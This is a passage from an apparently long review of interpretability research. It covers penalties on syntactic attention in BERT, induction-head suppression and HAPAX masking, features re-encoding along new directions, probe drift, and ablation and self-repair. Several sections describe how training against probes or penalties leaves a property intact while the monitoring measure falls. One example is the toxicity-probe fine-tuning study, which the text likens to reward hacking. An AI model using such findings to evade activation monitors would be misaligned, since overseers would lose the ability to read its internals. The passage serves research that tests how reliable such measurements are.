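where the sum runs over all pairs of words i and j in which one is the parent of the other. The term γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head in any layer gives from i to j, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ suppresses SAS, and a negative λ promotes it.

The SAS timing experiments used λ = 0.001 for suppression. This isn't comparable with the λ = 1 that worked best for ResNet18, because the selectivity penalty is an average that can't exceed 1, while the SAS penalty adds up the grammatical links in a passage of up to 512 tokens.

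The results below are averages over three random seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the researchers trained each model a little further on these tasks before testing it. Each cell shows the result after 100,000 training steps, followed by the result after 300,000.

| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 / 1.55 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
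| SAS suppressed | 2.02 / 1.76 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| SAS promoted | 2.39 / 2.17 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| SAS suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 / 1.55 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.76 |

### Pushing in both directions

Suppressing SAS throughout training raised BERT's loss by 0.25 at 100,000 steps, while promoting it raised the loss by 0.62. If the first increase showed that BERT depends on SAS, the second would show that it depends even more on SAS staying weak.

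Ordinary training already lowers the loss as far as it can, so a penalty that moves the network away from that result, in either direction, will usually raise the loss. The increase shows that the network's usual amount of SAS suits its other weights and its training, but it doesn't show that SAS is load-bearing for anything in particular.

The BLiMP scores are much better evidence. The model with promoted SAS had by far the worst loss and GLUE score, yet its grammar was as good as the ordinary model's. The model with suppressed SAS was less damaged overall, but its BLiMP score fell from 0.74 to 0.67. So overall damage alone can't explain the fall.

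Between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, the gap between the ordinary and suppressed models shrank from 0.05 to 0.01 on GLUE and from 0.25 to 0.21 in loss, but grew from 0.07 to 0.13 on BLiMP, which tests grammar. With more training, the suppressed model could apparently make up for what the penalty took away on most GLUE tasks, but not on grammar.

The main weakness is that the experiment used only three seeds, and the BLiMP gap is a little under twice its standard error at both points. Chen and colleagues report that the gap at 100,000 steps is statistically significant, but they used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one. It would be good to repeat the experiment with 20 seeds, the number Leavitt and Morcos used.

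Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a term that rewarded class selectivity. This reduced accuracy even at the weakest strength they tried, and a strong reward cut ResNet18's accuracy from about 52% to about 25%. At a strength of 2, networks trained to suppress selectivity were about 6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained to promote it. Since suppressing selectivity did not do the same harm, the harm from promoting it can't come merely from adding a selectivity term to the loss.

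The researchers also tested for an off-target effect, more directly than most experiments with penalties do. In ResNet20, rewarding selectivity left many units dead, meaning that they output zero for every image, so the network might have lost accuracy because it had fewer working units. The researchers repeated the experiment with a modified activation function that prevents units from dying. No dead units remained, but accuracy still fell sharply, so dead units were not the main cause.

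### Suppressing SAS for part of training

Chen and colleagues also varied when the penalty stopped. They suppressed SAS from the start of training, then set λ to zero after a chosen number of steps and trained as usual.

Suppression for the first 3,000 steps did no harm and may have helped. At 100,000 steps, the loss was 1.75, slightly better than the ordinary model's 1.77. Once the researchers lifted the penalty, SAS jumped sooner and by more than usual. By 300,000 steps the two models were equally good, so the benefit was only a faster start.

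Longer suppression had the opposite effect. SAS jumped later and by less, and when suppression lasted beyond a certain point, it didn't jump at all, even though the loss no longer penalised it.

The researchers explain this by a competing strategy for filling in words. Under suppression, the loss has its own sudden drop at around 6,000 steps, which they call the onset of an alternative strategy. Around then, the model starts to improve at predicting a hidden word from a long stretch of text, and it improves with shorter stretches only later. It also attends less to the nearest words. They think the model is learning to use the general content of a passage instead of local grammar, and that a model that has settled on this strategy doesn't go on to develop SAS in the usual way.

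Models whose penalty was lifted during this transition, at around 6,000 steps, ended up worse than the others on loss, GLUE, BLiMP and SAS. The others included models whose penalty was lifted later, so the damage didn't depend only on how long the penalty lasted. Models with a longer penalty had less time to recover before the comparison at 100,000 steps, but the pattern was much the same when the researchers tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after its penalty was lifted.

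All these models finished training on the same loss, so a better solution was equally available to each, and the differences between them come from their training histories. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a suppression cost as evidence. Early SAS would have looked dispensable if Chen and colleagues had tried only a penalty lasting 3,000 steps, and essential if they had tried only one lasting 6,000.

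The models released after the transition never had the usual jump in SAS, yet Chen and colleagues describe the damage to their BLiMP, GLUE and loss results as limited. This is the most puzzling result, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs the jump to handle grammar well. However, SAS may have risen gradually in these models, so they don't prove that a model can handle grammar without SAS.

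### Does BERT need SAS for grammar?

Chen and colleagues conclude that SAS is necessary for the development of grammatical capabilities. The experiment supports a weaker claim.

The suppressed models still had some grammatical ability. At 100,000 steps, the ordinary model scored 0.24 above guessing and the suppressed one 0.17, or about 70% as much. At 300,000 steps, the suppressed model's margin over guessing was about half the ordinary model's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the capabilities. The recovery on GLUE fits that description well, but the BLiMP scores show no sign of recovery. At most, SAS is necessary for the ordinary level of performance.

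A more serious problem is that the penalty not only discourages heads from specialising in grammatical relations but also penalises any head for attending strongly to a word's grammatical neighbours, which are often the most informative words in the sentence. A model that can't attend strongly to "builds" and "ugly" will predict "nests" poorly, whether or not specialised heads would help it.

The penalty applies only to the largest weight on each link, so a network could still gather information about a neighbour through many heads that each attend to it a little. The penalty discourages a head from reading one neighbour clearly, without mixing in other words.

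A network could also bypass the penalised links. In "These patients do respect themselves", both "patients" and "themselves" depend on the verb, so the penalty doesn't apply to a direct link between them. Such routes might be one reason the suppressed models stayed well above chance.

Grammar scores may have fallen because BERT needs heads that specialise in grammatical relations, or because it needs clear access to certain words and specialised heads are merely how it normally gets that access. Comparing the effects of promoting and suppressing SAS doesn't help to choose between these explanations. Promoting SAS leaves the access intact and suppressing it doesn't, so both explanations predict the BLiMP scores in the table. Attention also shifted away from nearby words in general, which fits the access explanation slightly better because it suggests that the penalty disturbed more than grammar.

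Chen and colleagues respond to this type of objection by accepting that the penalty may have affected something closely associated with SAS rather than SAS itself, but they say they aimed it as precisely as they could at grammatical structure. They also point out that grammar improved after the jump in SAS even when they shifted the time of that jump, which is good evidence that the two are linked. But a model that has just begun to attend closely to neighbouring words would show a rise in SAS, followed by better grammar, whether the improvement depended on SAS itself or on something closely associated with it.

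SAS could still be necessary for grammar even though the two were unrelated across the 25 models. A model may need only a certain minimum of SAS, and if all 25 had more than that, differences above the minimum wouldn't matter. The models with promoted SAS provide some support for this, since their grammar improved before SAS had finished rising.

A better control would penalise attention to other words that are just as close and just as informative but not grammatically linked. If BLiMP scores fell equally, the likely cause would be lost access to information. If they stayed high, the case for SAS would be much stronger. Another control would let the model attend to grammatical neighbours without restriction but prevent any single head from specialising in one relation.

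### Later evidence on grammar and attention

Direct follow-ups seem to be rare. The closest is a small part of a reading-time study, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), which applied a similar penalty to two-layer GPT-style models. BLiMP scores fell further as the penalty got stronger, which makes it less likely that the original result was specific to BERT or due to chance across three seeds. But the penalty again restricted access to grammatical neighbours, so the result doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct.

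*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked, during ordinary training, the attention from a word to the earlier word that determines its form, as "patients" determines "themselves". When a model belatedly mastered a grammatical rule, this attention rose in a few heads and stayed level or fell in others. The heads that changed most differed from rule to rule.

This is consistent with specialised heads helping with grammar, but it's only a correlation, since there was no penalty or other intervention. It also suggests that an overall SAS score is crude. A penalty on every grammatical link suppresses the heads for all rules at once, so a drop in the average BLiMP score can't show which heads mattered for which rule. It would be far more informative to penalise one type of relation at a time and check whether scores fall only on the matching BLiMP tests.

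Other work complicates the timing results. According to *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), Mita and colleagues found in 2025 that a transformer learned grammar better when they first restricted its attention mainly to nearby words, then slowly relaxed the limit. The idea comes from a theory of child development that limited memory helps infants learn small local patterns first.

Chen and colleagues had done nearly the reverse. Their penalty kept BERT from attending to many nearby words in the first 3,000 steps, because grammatical neighbours are often close together, and BERT also learned slightly faster. They suggested that SAS is a simple strategy that can crowd out better ones if a model adopts it too early. That may be right, but if a model can benefit from early restrictions that either favour or discourage local patterns, the benefit might have little to do with SAS.

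## Can a model satisfy the penalty and keep the function?

A penalty lowers a number that researchers use as a proxy for a feature. If the number falls and performance holds, the network may have learned to do without the feature. Or it may still be performing the same function in a form that the number doesn't capture (substitution). In that case, the result is no evidence that the function was unnecessary.

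Substitution is easy because the penalty acts on only one direction. Suppose a network represents a property along a direction v in its activations h, and researchers penalise R = ½(v·h)². The derivative of R with respect to h is (v·h)v, which has no component perpendicular to v. The penalty therefore weakens the property along v but doesn't stop the task loss from rebuilding it along a perpendicular direction. Similarly, *The Matching Principle* (2026) proves that a penalty on how strongly a network responds to chosen kinds of variation has no first-order effect along directions it doesn't measure.

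Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for selectivity along directions other than single units. A language-model experiment shows what can happen when the replacement is less obvious.

### Penalising the attention pattern behind copying

Text often repeats phrases, and transformers usually learn attention heads, called induction heads, that copy them. If a story has already mentioned Mrs Dursley and the current token is "Mrs", an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

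This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the earlier "Dursley" and the current "Mrs" initially share no information. A previous-token head in an earlier layer first records at "Dursley" that the token before it was "Mrs". The induction head then attends to the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

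Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that induction heads were the foundation for this ability, partly because the two develop around the same time. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to train models that copy as little as possible.

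They began with a penalty on the prefix-matching score. A head's score is the average attention it gives, from a repeated token, to the position just after that token's earlier occurrence. Researchers often measure it on a string of random tokens repeated once, because only copying can predict the second half. For a model with L layers and H heads per layer, the penalty was

L_pm = λ · (1/LH) · Σ PrefixMatching(l, h),

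where the sum runs over every head h in every layer l.

In one version, the researchers calculated the score on random sequences, which they fed to the model separately from its normal training text. The model overfitted to those sequences but kept both the attention pattern and the copying in natural text.

In another version, they calculated the score on the training text itself. The score then fell on both natural text and random sequences, but the model could still copy random sequences. Its attention patterns showed that if "Mrs Dursley smiled" appeared in the story, the model now attended to "smiled", one position later than usual. This probably works because a previous-token head has already left a record of "Dursley" there. The model would also need a way to find that position, such as a record of the token two places back. Attention to "smiled" doesn't count towards the prefix-matching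 score, so the penalty didn't discourage it.

The researchers tested copying directly. If they had measured only the score and the model's in-context learning, they might have wrongly concluded that in-context learning doesn't need copying. A direct test is more general than looking for the feature in other places, because it doesn't require guessing what form the replacement will take.

The penalty failed, but it showed that a transformer can copy without the standard attention pattern, so the pattern isn't load-bearing for copying in every network that can do it.

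### Induction heads that grew back

Şahin and colleagues also reset induction heads during training, replacing a head's weights with random ones whenever its prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. In a 160-million-parameter model, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads, training got stuck and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

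This striking example of optimisation resistance mainly shows that copying lowers the training loss, as expected when so much text is repetitive. It doesn't show that in-context learning depends on copying, and the next experiment suggests that much of it doesn't.

### Removing the reward for copying

Their eventual method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It changes which predictions count towards the loss, without adding a penalty on the network's internals. If two adjacent tokens have already appeared together in the passage, HAPAX leaves the second token of the repeat out of the loss. The model still receives the later "Dursley" as input, but its prediction of that token doesn't count. This rule excludes 31.7% of positions from the loss.

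The researchers trained billion-parameter models for 20,000 steps, with and without masking. HAPAX cut accuracy at copying random sequences by 66% relative to the ordinary model. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

Masking also means that the model learns from fewer predictions, so the researchers trained a control with the same number of positions masked at random. After 5,000 steps, the control's loss on held-out text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67 and well below HAPAX's 3.76. The gap therefore comes mainly from which predictions HAPAX masks rather than how many. But the control ran for only a quarter of the full training, so it doesn't show how random masking would affect in-context learning by the end.

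The researchers measured in-context learning without copying on 34 tasks that require a new answer. For example, one prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and the model must then give the capital of Egypt. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the five examples by chance, so the researchers also ran a version that kept the correct answer out of the examples. They added a model with 2.8 billion parameters in their 2026 revision.

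| Model | Accuracy, answer may appear in examples | Accuracy, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| 1B, HAPAX | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| 2.8B, ordinary | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| 2.8B, HAPAX | 25.2% | 30.3% |

In-context learning seems to have survived the loss of most copying, except on tasks that can be solved by copying. When the task was to pick the first of three listed words, accuracy at 1B fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. Copying is therefore load-bearing for some kinds of in-context learning, but apparently not for others.

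### How much should we trust the few-shot scores?

A task that asks which instrument a musician plays shows why the examples should exclude the correct answer. The task has only four possible answers, and the ordinary 1B model scored 23.9% when the correct one could appear in the examples and 0.0% when it couldn't, so the model had probably been repeating labels from the prompt.

However, excluding the answer also gives HAPAX an unfair advantage. On every prediction that counts towards its loss, a token that has already followed the current one is always wrong. Training therefore rewards HAPAX models for avoiding repetition, and their accuracy at repeating natural text did fall as training went on.

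In a few-shot prompt, a habit of not repeating earlier text can look like understanding. The 2.8B HAPAX model's accuracy at judging sentiment rose from 28.8% to 86.7% when the researchers removed the correct label from the examples. If a task has only two labels, the examples then contain only the wrong one, and a model can do well just by not repeating it. The standard test probably understates what HAPAX models can do, because the correct label appears in the examples and the same habit makes them less likely to give it.

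The fairest comparison is on tasks where excluding the answer makes almost no difference. On four language tasks, such as forming plurals and past tenses, HAPAX scored 39.8% against 30.3% at 1B, and 41.8% against 36.1% at 2.8B. On eight translation tasks, it scored 6.1% against 4.3%, and 13.3% against 9.6%. The translation scores are low, but these results show no sign that reducing copying did harm.

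About a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy remained, so these results can't show that a model with no copying at all would learn equally well. A stricter version of HAPAX also masked near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a space before it, and cut copying by 89%. It did almost as well as the ordinary model at naming capital cities (29.1% against 29.6%), but its average over all 34 tasks was 10.9%. Since it masked more than half of all positions, we can't tell whether the low average came from less copying or less training.

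A few heads in the HAPAX model still had high prefix-matching scores. Among the ten highest-scoring heads, six made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a head copies, just as a model with low scores may still be able to copy.

Some of the remaining prefix matching may date from the random starting weights, in which case its persistence would not show that the model needs it. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although those heads had not been trained.

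### Is it better to change the incentive than to penalise the structure?

Şahin and colleagues concluded that penalising attention patterns didn't suit their purpose, because the model tends to find another way to reach the same objective. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective by unintended means. The argument is convincing for their question, which is whether one capability depends on another. A loss that doesn't reward copying doesn't reward copying from an offset position either, whereas the designer of a penalty has to identify every possible form of copying in advance.

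But changing the incentive works only if researchers know which predictions depend on the function. Repeated pairs of tokens are easy to list, but grammar affects almost every word in a sentence. That makes it hard to see how Chen and colleagues could have masked the predictions that reward grammatical attention in BERT without masking most of the text.

Unlike the failed penalty, HAPAX can't show whether copying requires the standard attention pattern, because it reduces copying and induction heads together. The sentiment scores suggest that HAPAX also made copying harmful, rather than only removing the incentive to copy. A neutral test would have to make copying useless without making it harmful.

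### When the function moves to another component

A function can also move out of the part of the network that researchers are measuring. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added an output component that copies a token directly from earlier in the passage. They didn't penalise induction heads, but the modified models had only 4 of them on random sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

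Copying improved at the same time. With full attention, the modified model predicted the repeated half of a random sequence almost perfectly at every length tested. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model did worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary. Using the number of induction heads to measure copying would therefore have wrongly suggested that copying had got worse.

*Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) describes a similar movement of information within a model's activations. The researchers set aside some dimensions and trained a language model to record certain features there. The model came to depend on those dimensions when generating text, and its own duplicate encodings of the features faded, although the training didn't require either change. The researchers argue that duplicates take up space the model can use for something else. A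 feature can therefore fade from its usual place because a copy elsewhere has made the original redundant.

### Following a feature that moves

If a feature lies along a direction, researchers can track how it moves during training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained the image model DINOv2 to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. Every waterbird in the training pictures appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the model could classify them all correctly from the background alone.

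They located the background direction by comparing activations for pictures of the same birds on both backgrounds, then penalised the model's reliance on it. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model classified worst. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, this accuracy improved, but the model began to encode the background along a different direction, so they recalculated the direction every 100 steps. With penalties on the last layer, accuracy on the worst combination then reached 93–97.7%, compared with 51.6% without a penalty.

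How often to recalculate depends on how quickly the feature comes back. In a simplified linear model, Fel and colleagues show that the new encoding grows in proportion to the correlation between the feature and the errors the model is still making. The more a feature would help with the task, the faster a substitute forms. This is a problem for the whole method, because a small drop in performance under suppression is least reliable as evidence for the features most likely to be load-bearing.

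The form of the penalty also affects whether the model keeps encoding the feature. One penalty measured only how sensitive the output was to the background direction. Under it, the model stopped using the background, but pictures with land and water backgrounds remained distinguishable inside the model. Another penalty multiplied that sensitivity by the strength of the background in the activations, so it would be zero if either factor was. Under this penalty, the model stopped encoding the background, and the representations of the two kinds of picture merged.

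### A feature that a straight line can't separate

Recalculating a direction doesn't help if the feature no longer lies along one. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each 1 or −1, and always have the same sign over water and opposite signs over land. Both average zero on either background, so no single direction separates water from land. But a later layer can easily compute |a + b| − |a − b|, which is 2 over water and −2 over land.

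Fel and colleagues found this kind of encoding when they trained DINOv2 with representation erasure at an intermediate layer, which removes the difference between the average activations for water and land backgrounds. They measured each probe's AUC, which is how often it ranks a picture with a water background above one with a land background. Guessing gives 0.5. The original probe scored 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored over 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers. The failure of a linear probe, even a newly trained one, is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost a feature.

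### Changing the scale

Some loopholes are much simpler. If a penalty measures the size of an activation, a network can halve that activation and double the weights that read it. A squared penalty falls by three-quarters, and the output stays the same.

In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) identified a version of this problem in their own method. They trained a linear probe to detect a concept, such as stripes in an image, and penalised the length of the probe's weight vector. They reasoned that if the activations held no information about the concept, the best weight vector would be zero. But if the network doubles its activations, a weight vector half as long gives the same predictions, so the penalty can fall while the concept remains.

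Their solution was batch normalisation, which gives each unit's activations a standard average and spread across a batch of examples. The usual version also has an adjustable scale for each unit, which researchers would have to hold constant to close the loophole completely. The selectivity index and the prefix-matching score don't have this problem, because rescaling a unit multiplies the index's numerator and denominator by the same factor, and a head's attention weights always sum to one.

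### When the probe goes out of date

A probe's accuracy can also fall because ordinary training has changed the activations it reads. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes' performance dropped almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The activations still contained the information, since a linear transformation plus a constant shift, fitted by comparing activations from before and after the extra training, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance.

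Researchers who penalise a property and then test for it with the original probe may mistake drift in the model's representations for suppression. Applying the same probe to a matched model trained without the penalty would show how much of the fall in the probe's accuracy is due to drift. Training a new probe on each model would show whether the property is still readable.

Dingeto also describes a case in which new probes failed. The extra objective pulled a model's activations towards versions reconstructed from a written description of them. At every strength tested, the new probes couldn't read details that probes had read before, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, didn't change. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, but the new probes were linear, so the model may still have encoded it non-linearly, as Fel and colleagues found.

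Even if the details had disappeared, they may have served no function, like the stray letter c in the earlier toy task. In the same paper, Dingeto trained models to keep chosen details readable and found that altering the activations at that point barely changed the models' behaviour.

### Refitting probes after a penalty

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a model against a set of probes and then tested new ones. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on toxic online comments and added a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times a fixed probe's estimate that the activations were toxic. The table gives the AUC of the probes used in the penalty, separate probes trained beforehand, and new probes trained afterwards.

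| Training | Probes in the penalty | Separate probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty slightly weakened the probes it used, but new probes worked about as well as they did without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz think that training mostly lowered the probes' scores for all responses, while toxic responses still scored higher than harmless ones. A researcher who looked only at the average score could have wrongly concluded that training had removed toxicity from the activations.

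The model's behaviour hardly changed either. It gave toxic responses to 35 of 100 test prompts with the penalty and 38 without it. The researchers used only one random seed and describe their results as noisy, so this difference isn't good evidence that the penalty reduced toxicity.

They also tried training the model to prefer the less toxic of two responses. When they used one probe to pick the preferred response, new probes scored 0.926, and when they used ten, new probes scored 0.992. When they used a separate text classifier instead, new probes scored only 0.770, although that training had not involved a probe. Training can therefore make toxicity harder to read from a model's activations simply by changing its responses, so a poor score from a new probe isn't enough to show that a penalty on the activations removed the property.

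## Does ablation give the same answer?

Ablation is a more direct way than a penalty to test whether a trained network currently uses a feature. But as the two-route network showed, it can't measure how easily training could have replaced the feature. Its results also depend on what researchers put in the feature's place.

### Four ways to remove a component

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main options, and each answers a slightly different question.

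- Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. What happens if the component contributes nothing at all?
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs. What happens if it gives the same typical output whatever the text says?
- Resample ablation uses its output on another input, chosen at random. What happens if it responds to the wrong text?
- Optimal ablation searches for the constant output that does the least damage. How well can the rest of the network perform, as it stands, with no information from this component?

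All four remove everything the component had computed about the current input, but the replacement can do harm of its own. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from the replacement "spoofing". If a head normally passes on the name "Mary" and resampling makes it pass on "Peter", the later layers lose the right name and also receive a wrong one. The replacement can also conflict with the rest of the activations and put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

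In a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI), a typical prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", and the model should predict "Mary". For the median component of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So on this test, most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods came from the replacement value.

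Optimal ablation is the closest of the four to a suppression cost, because both depend on the best performance achievable without the component. But optimal ablation adjusts only the replacement value, whereas retraining can adjust every weight.

### When ablation exaggerates the need

The simplest reason ablation can exaggerate a component's importance is that it produces unfamiliar activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later, relevant components inputs outside the range they received in training. The researchers had to keep more components to maintain good performance when they used zero ablation.

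A good control for an ablation is a disturbance of the same size that is unrelated to what the component computes. If this disturbance does as much damage as the ablation, the damage is not evidence that the network needed the component's information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies this idea to a vision model.

Co-adaptation, in which other parts of a network come to rely on a component they learned alongside, is harder to control for. A later layer might subtract 5 from an activation because an earlier component always adds 5. Zeroing the earlier component leaves the subtraction in place. Optimal ablation can fix this because the missing amount is constant, but it can't fix more complex reliance. A penalty applied from the start of training may prevent the reliance from forming.

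In the extreme case, a component is vestigial, meaning that it no longer does anything useful and other parts merely cancel its output. Suppose a head raises the score of one answer on certain inputs, and a later component lowers it by the same amount. The network could lose both without harm, but the effect of ablating only the head depends on what triggers the subtraction. If the original text triggers it, the later component still lowers the score after the head is removed, and the useless head looks load-bearing. If the head's output triggers it, the subtraction disappears along with the head, and ablation correctly shows that the head is useless.

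The closest evidence comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, who studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons from its normal value (d = 1), through no information (d = 0), to the value for the opposite verdict (d = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted

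contribution = own + γd,

where "own" is the part's contribution when the core carries no information. A negative γ means that the part works against the core. Of the 81 parts, 52 had a reliably negative γ and 16 a reliably positive one. Trained networks therefore do contain parts that push against each other. But the opposition here was only partial, the core neurons were very useful, and the opposing parts tracked the core, so removing the core wouldn't leave them pushing against nothing. Nobody seems to have clearly demonstrated a vestigial component of the kind that would fool ablation.

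### When ablation hides the need

Ablation can also make an important component look dispensable. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares it with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. Suppose two components each contribute 2 on input A and −1 on input B, and the network answers "yes" if the total is positive. The totals are 4 and −2. Copying either component's value from A into B raises B's total to 1 and changes the answer to "yes". Deleting either component from B leaves a total of −1, so the answer is still "no". The effect of patching depends on how much a component's value differs between the inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its value on one of them. Khemais proves that neither effect limits the size of the other.

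In language models, unlike in that example, the remaining components often change their behaviour after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

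Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation, called self-repair, for individual attention heads. They used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's logit. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

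If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Self-repair happens partly because the model divides its activations by their overall size before computing logits. Removing a head often makes the activations smaller, so this step scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They also found small sets of neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write, and erase less of it after an ablation.

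### Spare parts or released brakes?

A network might compensate for an ablation because it has backups, or because the ablation weakens a component that was suppressing the answer. A backup is already a partial substitute for the ablated feature, whereas weakening a suppressing component can restore no more than that component was taking away.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some heads act as backups for others. On the IOI test, three heads in GPT-2 Small play a large part in writing the correct name. Removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight other heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three together with the eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Holding the eight at their normal outputs while removing the three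 lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits, which shows that the eight heads' increased output had been compensating for the removal.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such heads aren't backups that switch on only after a failure. On the same test, seven of the ten heads they could examine followed the straight-line formula, all with a negative γ. Such a backup should stay flat and then rise, whereas these heads responded in proportion to the signal even before it was gone. This is good evidence against a simple switch, but the heads are still useful as replacements, since Gong and colleagues showed that freezing them does harm.

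The latest measurements suggest that both processes are involved and that self-repair weakens in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed name-retrieving heads from six Pythia models and split the compensation into parts that sum exactly to the total. One part comes from heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. In another model, GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. The score-lowering heads accounted for 0.32 of this, and other heads and layers for 0.51.

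For a fair comparison, model sizes were compared at the point where the removed heads had been contributing 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss and slightly more. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 of the 0.5. Its brakes were weaker before the ablation, at about 5% of the correct name's normal lead compared with 25% in the smallest model, and its other heads also compensated less. Ablation would therefore make these heads look useless in the small model and fairly important in the large one, even though the direct loss was the same. These results cover one kind of task and mainly one family of models, and 12 billion parameters is modest by 2026 standards, so we shouldn't assume that self-repair disappears in frontier models.

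Self-repair may also reduce the performance lost to suppression, depending on how broad the penalty is. If the penalty applies to only one head, training can strengthen that head's backups. A penalty on every head of a given type suppresses the backups too, so performance may drop sharply even when removing any single head does no harm.

### One question, both tests

Aoyama and Wilcox used ablation and suppression to investigate the same puzzle. People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, so a language model's probabilities can help predict reading times. The researchers measured how much adding these probabilities to simple facts such as word length and frequency improved a statistical model's predictions of reading times. During training, this gain grows and then levels off or shrinks, even though the language model keeps improving.

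Earlier work had put the turning point at about two billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that it comes instead when specialised attention heads appear, both induction heads and the grammatical heads behind SAS. They examined Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and trained small GPT-2 models with zero, one or two layers. Their reading data came from Dundee, Provo, Natural Stories and MECO. On all but MECO, the fit was best at about the time the specialised heads appeared, although that time varied greatly between models. The fit never got worse for a model with no attention layers.

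However, the one-layer model did get worse, and a single layer can't form induction heads. So induction heads can't be the whole explanation.

The ablation test switched off one head at a time in five models, at five points in training, and measured the change in fit. Correlating that change with how specialised each head was gave 200 correlations across the four datasets and two kinds of head. In Pythia-70M after two billion tokens, removing strong induction heads clearly improved the fit to the Dundee data (a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads). But in the small GPT-2 models, removing induction heads tended to hurt the fit, while removing grammatical heads tended to help. More than half of the model checkpoints showed no significant correlation.

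Aoyama and Wilcox report that no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and conclude that specific heads aren't the cause. The claim about significance is puzzling because, by the usual formula, a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads has a p-value below one in a million, far below the corrected threshold of 0.00025. The conflicting directions are a better reason to doubt a simple explanation based on specific heads.

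The suppression test used two-layer GPT-2 models trained on 10 billion tokens with a penalty on either SAS or copying. With the SAS penalty at λ = 0.001, SAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. At λ = 0.01, it hardly rose. Both strengths of the copying penalty kept prefix-matching scores near zero. The table compares the models' final fit to reading times with that of an ordinary model.

| Penalty | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
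|---|---|---|
| SAS | Usually better; levelled off on Natural Stories instead of falling | Usually better; kept improving on Natural Stories |
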